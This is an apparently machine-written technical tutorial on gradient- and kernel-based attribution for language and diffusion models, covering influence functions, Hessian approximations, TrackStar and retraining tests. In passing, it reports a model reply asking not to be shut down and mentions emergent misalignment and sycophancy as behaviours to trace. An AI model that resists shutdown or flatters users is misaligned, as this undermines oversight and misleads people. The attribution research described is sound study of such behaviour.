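# Gradient-based and kernel-based explanation of generative models

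## Generative models, gradients and what an explanation is for

A generative model learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new text, images or sound resembling them. Chatbots run on language models, and many image generators run on diffusion models. A model's behaviour comes from a very long series of small numerical adjustments, each a response to a few training examples, so when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, there is no faulty line of code to find. Gradient-based and kernel-based explanation methods try to trace an output back to what produced it, usually the training examples but sometimes the prompt or a part of the network.

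### How the models learn

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training text already contains the right answer, so it is easy to measure how badly the model did, and that measure is the loss. For one text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), the loss is

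$$L(x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta).$$

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) works through the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Training should raise the probability of "jumps" after "The quick brown fox", and of "over" after "jumps". If the model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 3.0 if the probability is 0.05.

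A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, each training step takes an image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random from 1 to 1,000, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ starts near 1, where the image is almost clean, and falls towards 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the noise level and estimates the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over noise levels and draws:

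$$L(x_0;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2.$$

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of what it estimates to be noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the early steps determine the overall structure and the later ones add detail.

A language model's loss on a text is exactly the negative log-probability it gives that text, but a diffusion model's loss on an image is only a proxy for the image's probability. This is because Ho and colleagues dropped some weighting terms from their loss after finding that images came out better without them. The diffusion loss also depends on random draws, so estimating its gradient requires averaging over many of them.

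The gradient is the list of rates at which a quantity, here the loss, changes as each parameter changes. Training moves the parameters a small distance against it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L.$$

Take a toy model with two parameters, currently $(1.0, 0.5)$, a gradient of $(2, -1)$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. The new parameters are $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the loss on that example falls by roughly $0.1 \times (2^2 + 1^2) = 0.5$. (Real training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and most optimisers rescale the step, but the principle is the same.)

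That step also changes the loss on every other example. Suppose another text has gradient $(1, 1)$ at the same point. The dot product of the two gradients is $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 1$, so the loss on the other text falls by about 0.1. If its gradient were $(-1, 1)$, the dot product would be $-3$ and its loss would rise by about 0.3. Training on one example helps or hurts another according to how well their gradients line up, and much of the field builds on this relationship.

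A gradient describes only the slope at one point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. Curvature matters when estimating the effect of removing a training example, because the parameters that minimize the loss on the remaining examples are farther away when the loss is flatter. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that makes $10^{18}$ entries, so every practical method approximates the Hessian or leaves it out.

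*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook account of the stages in which developers train a language model. Pretraining fits the model to a huge general corpus, often trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or another model, rate higher. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning minimise the same next-token loss, so one attribution formula can work for both. But the pretraining dataset is so much larger that retraining a large model to check an explanation is usually practical only for fine-tuning.

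### Similarity as a kernel

A kernel is a function that takes two examples and returns a number for how similar they are. Counting shared words gives a simple one:

| | the cat sat | the cat slept | the market slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the cat sat** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **the cat slept** | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **the market slept** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A kernel's table of similarities must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues (the eigenvalues here are about 6.4, 2.0 and 0.6). The eigenvalue condition excludes incoherent judgements. Suppose someone gave a similarity of 1 to each sentence with itself, to the first and second sentences, and to the second and third, but 0 to the first and third. If the first sentence is just like the second and the second is just like the third, the first cannot be wholly unlike the third. The table of these ratings has an eigenvalue of about $-0.41$, so the condition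 excludes it.

Equivalently, a function is a kernel exactly when we can describe each example by a list of numbers so that the function returns the dot product of two examples' lists. In the table above, the list has one entry per word, 1 if the sentence contains the word and 0 if not. A gradient is also a list of numbers, so the dot product of two gradients is a kernel. The tangent kernel compares two inputs this way, using the gradient of the model's output for each input.

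### What the explanation is about

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) examines, among other outputs, a response in which a language model expressed a desire not to be shut down. Someone puzzled by this response might want to know which texts in the training data made the model answer this way. They might also want to know which words of the prompt, or which layers of the network, produced the answer on this occasion. Or they might want to know what range of answers the model has learned to give, and how often it would say something similar if asked a thousand times.

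Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. The phrase "shut down" in the prompt may well have triggered the response, but that doesn't show where the model learned to respond to the phrase with a plea. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who attribute outputs to input features, to training data and to internal components have worked mostly separately, though they use the same few techniques: changing something and watching the output, taking a gradient, or fitting a linear approximation. The question about the range of outputs falls outside that scheme because it concerns a whole distribution, and researchers use kernels there to compare one set of samples with another.

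Training data attribution scores each training example for its contribution to a model's output. The first step is to define a query, which expresses the output or behaviour as a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual choices, including the negative log-likelihood of a text for language models and the noise-prediction loss for diffusion models. A behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them, is harder to express this way because no single response captures it. One option in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) is to add up the loss over a set of test responses. A query built from one response depends on its exact wording as much as its meaning, so the scores may track the wording.

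### Harms and remedies

Some people want these explanations because they are curious about how models generalise, but many want them because a model did something harmful. These harms fall roughly into three groups.

A generative model can cause harm by recommending a dangerous treatment, flattering a user into a bad decision or carrying out a request it should refuse. In a puzzling variant called emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, produces broadly harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. A model can also reproduce private or copyrighted material, or produce skewed output that misrepresents or leaves out some group of people. Efforts to reduce other harms can cause this skew. Van Duijn and colleagues note that automated filters against toxic text can wrongly remove legitimate writing in African American English, and the model then learns less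 of it.

An explanation that points to training data opens up several remedies:

- Filtering: remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.
- Relabelling: keep the question and correct the answer attached to it.
- Rewriting: keep the useful content of an example and change the harmful part.
- Unlearning: train the existing model further so as to cancel the effect of chosen examples, without starting over.
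- Giving credit: name or pay the people whose work contributed. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, have this in view for musicians, and *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) scores whole contributors instead of single images.

Filtering works as long as the top of the ranking is right, even if the scores further down are meaningless. Assigning credit, however, requires the size of the score to be right for every contributor, including those with a small share.

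### Testing an attribution by retraining

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat an attribution as a prediction about what would happen if the training data were different, which one can test by changing the data and retraining. They call it subjective and often unreliable to judge attributions by whether the top-ranked examples seem relevant. Two images can look alike without one having much effect on what the model does with the other.

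The simplest such test removes one example. Write $S$ for the training set, $\theta(S)$ for the parameters that result from training on it, and $f$ for the query. The leave-one-out effect of example $z_i$ is

$$\Delta_i = f(\theta(S \setminus \{z_i\})) - f(\theta(S)).$$

Influence functions, the best-known attribution method, estimate how removing one training example would change a model's output, without retraining the model. Measuring this leave-one-out effect directly takes one training run per example, which *Under the Influence* (2026) calls infeasible at the scale of large language models. The measurement is also noisy, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, and this randomness usually changes the output more than removing one example does. In a small experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), predicted and measured leave-one-out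 effects were nearly uncorrelated until averaged over a very large number of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of only 1,024 text sequences, with 50 random seeds.

Removing many training examples at once changes a model's output more, and more consistently, than removing one. The linear datamodeling score, introduced by Park and colleagues, relies on this effect. The tester draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over many queries.

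Here is an invented case with four training examples and four retrained models. The query is the probability of a harmful answer, and the method has scored example A at 5, B at 3, C at 1 and D at $-2$.

| Model trained on | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| A and D | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 |
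| C and D | $-1$ | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0. With $n$ models and rank differences $d$, Spearman's formula gives

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8.$$

A score of 1 would mean a perfect ordering, and 0 would mean no relation. If the method had given C a score of 12 instead of 1, the sums would be 8, 15, 3 and 10, and the linear datamodeling score would drop to $-0.6$. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a single badly scaled score can spoil the result in this way, because the prediction adds up all the scores in a subset. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the linear datamodeling score unchanged, since it depends only on the order of the sums. A good linear datamodeling score therefore doesn't show that a method gets the size of an effect right.

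Adding up scores also assumes that examples contribute independently, and they may not. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer only if it was trained on at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D. Of the six possible pairs, four produce the answer and two don't. The four examples have symmetrical roles, so any method that treats such examples alike gives them equal scores. Every pair then has the same sum, and the scores can't show which pairs produce the answer. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses a small case with the same split to distinguish good summed scores from good predictions.

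The test also takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues suggested 100 to 500 retrained models, and testers commonly train several per subset to average out chance. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculated how much the remaining noise lowers the measured correlation. If $\lambda$ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and $R$ is the number of runs per subset, then the Pearson correlation is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2, an early language model. With the usual five runs, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.39 on the images and 0.48 on the text, so figures from different experiments are not directly comparable. Their correction estimates and removes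 the noise, and it reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

Researchers disagree about what should count as an explanation of a generated output. Some look for the training examples that influenced it, and this approach has its own version for image generators. Some treat the whole trained model as a kernel machine, which produces its output by comparing a new input with every training example. Others examine the prompt and the network's internal parts, compare many outputs to see what the model has learned to produce, or trace a concept such as "harmful" rather than a particular example. They also judge explanations differently, by whether the scores predict the effect of retraining, whether the top-ranked examples have the property being traced, or whether removing those examples makes the model less harmful. A method can do well on one of these tests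 and badly on another. For instance, a method that selects training examples resembling a harmful output may miss dissimilar examples that caused it and include similar ones that had no effect.

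## Explaining an output by the training examples that changed it

The counterfactual view explains an output by the training examples without which it would have been different. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) give a small case where this works very well. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the roughly 20,000 patients were children under ten, and three of those 24 had returned. They then deleted the records of 20 children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had. The retrained model made wrong predictions about many of the children in the test set.

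Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But for a randomly chosen misclassified child, the four children remaining in the training data had an estimated influence on the prediction 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patients.

A search for similar examples can miss how training images affect a model's output. In a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found training images of 7s that made the model less confident that a test image was a 7. In another model, a picture of a dog was among the training images that most helped it recognise a fish.

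Redundant training examples are a problem for the counterfactual view. If a thousand web pages give the capital of Poland, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, yet the model presumably learned the capital from those pages. Influence functions partly avoid the problem because they measure the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, so each page can still get a small score. However, once a model has learned a fact thoroughly, the gradients for that fact are close to zero, and so are the scores. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) suggests this as one reason its method found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts.

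The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel set out the influence function in 1974, and from 1977 Dennis Cook and others developed measures of how much a regression depends on each data point. Koh and Liang cite a dataset of 24 points and 10 parameters as typical of that early work. They made the calculation feasible for neural networks.

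### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i;\theta).$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to a new place, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the gradient of the new total is zero:

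$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Write $\Delta$ for the move $\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. Over a short distance, a gradient changes by roughly the Hessian times the distance moved. With $H$ for the Hessian of $R$, this gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z;\hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon\, \nabla^2 L(z;\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0.$$

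The first term is zero. The term $\epsilon\, \nabla^2 L\, \Delta$ multiplies two small quantities together, so the derivation drops it as well. What remains is

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z;\hat\theta).$$

The query $f$ then changes by about $\nabla f^\top \Delta$. Deleting an example takes away its weight of $1/n$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

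$$f(\theta(S \setminus \{z\})) - f(\theta(S)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z;\hat\theta).$$

If the query is the loss on some text, swapping that text with the training example leaves the product unchanged. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) work in the reverse direction in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train the model briefly on the output and look for the training texts whose losses change most.

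### The mean of four numbers

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and estimate a single parameter $\theta$ by minimising the squared loss $(\theta - z)^2$. The best estimate is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is $2(4 - 10) = -12$, and the Hessian is 2. The query is the estimate itself, so $\nabla f = 1$, and the predicted change from dropping 10 is

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{-12}{2} = -1.5.$$

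The formula therefore predicts an estimate of 2.5, but the true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The other three deletions show the same pattern:

| Number dropped | Predicted estimate | True estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 |

The predicted changes are in the right order, but each is three quarters of the true change. The gap comes entirely from the term that the derivation dropped. With that term included and $\epsilon = -1/4$, the curvature is $2 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 1.5$ instead of 2, and the change is $-3/1.5 = -2$, which is exact. Deleting the 10 removes its share of the curvature as well as its gradient. Only three numbers then contribute curvature, so the estimate moves a third farther than the formula without that term predicts.

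With a thousand numbers the gap would be about 0.1%, but it can be large even in a large dataset. In linear regression, the true change in the parameters is the predicted change divided by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, meaning how strongly the example's label affects its own fitted value. In the mean of four numbers, $h$ is 1/4. An example that is the only one of its kind can have a leverage near 1 in a dataset of any size, and the formula then badly underestimates the effect of removing it. Deleting many examples at once also widens the gap. If a tenth of the numbers in a long list are deleted, the predicted change in the mean is 10% too small.

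Neural networks add further errors, because training rarely reaches a minimum and there may be many minima to reach.

### Handling the Hessian

The simplest way to handle the Hessian is to ignore it and score examples by gradient similarity, which needs one gradient per example and nothing else. (TracIn, a well-known variant, adds up the dot products over several saved checkpoints.) This amounts to assuming that the loss is equally curved in every direction, and the assumption can even get the sign wrong. Take the earlier pair of gradients, $(2, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, whose dot product of 1 suggests that each example helps the other. Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. The influence function divides by these numbers:

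$$\frac{2 \times 1}{4} + \frac{-1 \times 1}{0.5} = 0.5 - 2 = -1.5.$$

The second parameter moves much farther because the loss is flatter along it. The two examples conflict in this parameter, so extra weight on one now raises the loss on the other.

Computing the exact answer takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, and for a billion parameters $p^3$ alone is $10^{27}$. Koh and Liang avoided constructing the full Hessian. Multiplying the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeating such products converges on $H^{-1}\nabla f$. Each training example then requires only its gradient and a dot product. On a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters, the predicted and measured effects of deleting single images had a correlation of 0.86. They measured these effects by continuing training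 from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch, which makes the effects easier to predict.

That classifier had not reached a minimum, so its Hessian had some negative eigenvalues. Along a direction with negative curvature the formula points the wrong way, and along a flat one it gives an infinite answer. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues. Without damping, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 would multiply the gradient by 1,000. With $\lambda = 0.1$ that factor falls to about 9.9, while the factor for a direction with a curvature of 100 stays at roughly 0.01. A very large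 $\lambda$ scales all directions almost equally, which brings the method back to gradient similarity.

Damping also changes the estimate to where the trained parameters would move if $z$ had more weight and there were a penalty for moving away from the current parameters and outputs. This is a more local change than retraining from scratch without $z$.

Repeated multiplication has to start again for every query and often takes thousands of steps. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) avoids this by building an approximation of $G$ that is easy to invert. Take a layer with $M$ inputs $a$ and $P$ outputs $s = Wa$, and write $\delta$ for the gradient with respect to $s$. The gradient for the weight joining input $j$ to output $i$ is $\delta_i a_j$, so the whole list of weight gradients is the Kronecker product $a \otimes \delta$, which contains every entry of $a$ times every entry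 of $\delta$. The layer's part of $G$ is then

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\delta^\top\right] = A \otimes S.$$

The approximation in the middle assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. K-FAC also assumes that different layers don't interact. In return, the inverse splits into two small inverses. If $V$ is a gradient arranged in the shape of the weight matrix, then multiplying it by the inverse of $G$ gives

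$$S^{-1} V A^{-1}.$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million. Inverting $A$ and $S$ takes on the order of $M^3 + P^3$ operations, but this is done only once per model, and every later query reuses the result. To estimate $S$, Grosse and colleagues sample the next tokens from the model's predictions instead of using the real text, because the average matches $G$ only when the tokens are sampled this way.

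EK-FAC corrects some of the error from the independence assumption. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs whose squares average 4 and 1, and two outputs with uncorrelated gradients whose squares average 2 and 0.5. K-FAC then gives the four weights curvatures of 8, 2, 2 and 0.5. But if the second input tends to be active when the second output's gradient is large, the true curvature for the weight connecting them might be 1.5 instead of 0.5. K-FAC would then estimate that the weight moves three times as far as it should. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ but measures the curvature along each of them directly, so here it would store 1.5.

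EK-FAC needs another pass over the data and more memory. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, it stores 5.25 numbers for every weight. Grosse and colleagues applied it to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and left out the attention layers.

### Compressing and normalising gradients

Even with a cheap Hessian, an attribution method needs a gradient for every training example, and each gradient is as large as the model. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, stores a compressed version of each one:

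$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z, q) = \frac{G(z) \cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z) \rVert\, \lVert G(q) \rVert}.$$

It works in four steps:

1. Divide each entry of the gradient by its typical size, $\sqrt{V}$, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate. The optimiser already keeps an estimate of $V$ during training.
2. Multiply by a random matrix $P$, which shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving dot products.
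3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is the autocorrelation matrix of the compressed gradients. This is TrackStar's main stand-in for the Hessian, and it reduces the weight of directions in which many examples have large gradients.
4. Divide by the length of the result, so that the score is a cosine.

If the random matrix acted on the gradient as one long list, it would need 69 billion entries to compress the gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers. TrackStar instead multiplies the gradient matrix by a thin random matrix on each side. The two thin matrices have only about 524,000 entries in total, and the result is a 64 by 64 matrix.

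$R$ also includes gradients from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. All the factual queries used stock phrases, such as "is located in the following country", and without this adjustment many of the top results resembled the queries only in phrasing.

Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes, but a new query needs only one new gradient and a set of dot products. To compare versions of the method, they took one extra training step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average rise was 0.04 percentage points for passages chosen by the dot product of rescaled gradients, 1.95 for the cosine and 2.11 for the full method, so nearly all of the improvement came from normalising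 the gradients. This test measures the effect of seeing a passage once more, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it. Keyword search did worse on this test but was better at finding passages that state the fact.

Normalising helps because long passages have large gradients and would otherwise fill the top of the ranking whatever they are about. But it discards the size of the effect. In the example of the four numbers, the cosine would give 1 and 3 the same score, although dropping 1 moves the mean by 1 and dropping 3 moves it by only 0.33. Normalising can also favour very short texts, which is how *Under the Influence* explains fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." among the top results for factual queries. Cosine scores are therefore much better suited to finding examples worth reading than to dividing credit among them.

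| Method | Stand-in for the Hessian | Extra work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | None | Equal curvature in every direction |
| Repeated multiplication | Damped $H$ or $G$ | Often thousands of steps per query | The steps converge |
| TrackStar | Autocorrelation of compressed gradients | One pass over the gradients | Directions with large gradients are the curved ones |
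| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | One pass over the data | Inputs independent of output gradients; no interaction between layers |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's eigenvectors with measured curvatures | A further pass | K-FAC's eigenvectors are right; no interaction between layers |

### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. On the smallest, EK-FAC matched the damped, local version of the counterfactual about as well as repeated multiplication did, and better than gradient similarity did. They did not test whether it predicted the results of actual retraining, which would have taken far too much compute.

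Computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would have taken about as much computation as pretraining. Scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query reduced the work, but it missed any connection that didn't depend on shared words. Most results instead came from scanning at least 10 million sequences from the corpus and using each training gradient for dozens of queries at once.

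The clearest finding was that larger models drew on more abstractly related text. One query was the reply in which an assistant asked not to be shut down. For the smallest model, all top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top sequences included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. For a word problem about selling clips, a top sequence for the smallest model was a legal text about elevator clips, while one for the largest was a worked calculation of people's average number of friends. English texts also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of a query as the models grew.

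The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, and the analysis covered only pretraining. It therefore shows which texts made such a reply possible before fine-tuning, but doesn't explain why the assistant gave that reply rather than another. The small model's scores may also be for a reply it would never have written. More recent work found similar results in much smaller models. *Under the Influence* found that, for sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", models trained on more text drew more on sentences that were only related to the construction.

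Grosse and colleagues also found that a training sentence's influence depended on its word order. They made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various invented training sentences would help a model complete it. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and removing any mention of the presidency did not change it further, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone. Translation showed the same effect. One text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query, and putting the Mandarin first reduced this to 0.030.

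They suggest that a model represents words it has already read in its lower layers and words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so what it learns in one set of layers doesn't carry over to the other. But influence functions describe only small changes around the final parameters, and a model could still learn to reverse facts over a long training run.

Influence was also spread across many sequences. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence in the training data would multiply the probability of the reply by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose distributions they plotted on the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. Famous quotations were a partial exception, because the top sequences all contained the quotation. For a typical reply, then, removing any single text would usually not have changed the model's answer. The counterfactual explanation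 has to refer to a large group of texts, of which the top ten are only a sample.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to test whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers they have seen. For each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple, such as calculating $(7 - 4) \times 7$ or finding the slope of a line between two points.

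For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the top 500 documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Answers missing from the data don't fully explain the low figures for reasoning, because a random part of the 5 million documents contained intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that had not ranked highly.

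The documents that ranked highly often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for computing a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Material from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the data overall.

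Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and were not retrieving answers. Similar formatting explains part of the correlation between questions, but they mostly found no correlation for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. A harder objection is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data. If the models relied on a few rare documents for each calculation, the sample would probably miss them. The researchers consider this unlikely for arithmetic on small numbers, where relevant documents are common, and that seems right. The result may not extend to harder problems, for which closely matching documents are rarer.

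They also checked the method by retraining, though only on fine-tuning data. Removing the highest-scoring documents lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. This supports using EK-FAC scores in general, but it doesn't test the claim about pretraining.

### What newer tools make practical

These early studies relied on companies' internal code and large budgets. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that offers TrackStar, K-FAC and EK-FAC as settings in a configuration file. A user with many queries can store compressed gradients on disk and reuse them. A user with a few fixed queries can instead compute each training gradient once, record its scores and discard it, which needs little storage and no compression. Analyzing fine-tuning can take even fewer resources, because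 developers often train only a small add-on called an adapter, and the library can restrict the gradients to the adapter's parameters.

The library also helps with behaviours that no single text captures. The user has the model answer a prompt many times, and an LLM judge scores how strongly each answer shows the behaviour. The query then gives answers with above-average scores a positive weight and those with below-average scores a negative weight.

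Two methods in Bergson follow the training process instead of relying on the final parameters. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each. MAGIC works backwards through every training step and computes exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the result. Quirke and colleagues compared these with the older methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models. The linear datamodeling score was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. Most of the error in the older methods therefore seems to come from their approximations, rather than from using a small change in weight to estimate the effect of a deletion.

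MAGIC can also score individual training tokens for fairly large models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology with potential for misuse. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. But both SOURCE and MAGIC need checkpoints from the training run. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters, so outsiders can apply these methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves. Tracing such a model's behaviour back to its pretraining data still requires access to that data and a method like EK-FAC or TrackStar.

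## Explaining a trained model as a kernel machine

Unlike an influence function, which concerns hypothetical changes to the training data, the kernel view takes the output the model actually gives and divides it among the training examples. In a kernel machine, the output for a new input $x$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b.$$

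Here $a_i$ is the weight of example $i$, and $b$ is a constant. If a model has this form, the terms of the sum fully explain its output. A neural network doesn't keep its training examples to compare new inputs with, so it is surprising that gradient descent produces something close to a kernel machine.

### The tangent kernel of one training step

Suppose a model takes one step of gradient descent on its total loss. Write $\ell'_i$ for the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes as the model's output for that example rises. By the chain rule, the gradient of that loss is $\ell'_i \nabla f(x_i)$, so the parameters move by

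$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta = -\eta \sum_i \ell'_i\, \nabla f(x_i).$$

If the step is small, the output for any input $x$ changes by about $\nabla f(x)$ times this move:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i \ell'_i\, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x_i) = -\eta \sum_i \ell'_i\, K(x, x_i).$$

The dot product in the middle is the tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if changing the parameters affects their outputs in the same way. Each training example changes the output for $x$ in proportion to its similarity to $x$ and to the model's error on that example. Kernels that compare one generator with another work on finished outputs.

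Take the model $f(x) = ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ both starting at zero. Its gradient is $(x, 1)$, so the tangent kernel is $K(x, x') = xx' + 1$. The training set has a target of 1 at $x = 1$ and another at $x = -1$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$. At the start $\ell' = f - y = -1$ for both examples. With a step size of 0.1, the kernel formula says that $f(2)$ rises by

$$0.1 \times (3 - 1) = 0.2.$$

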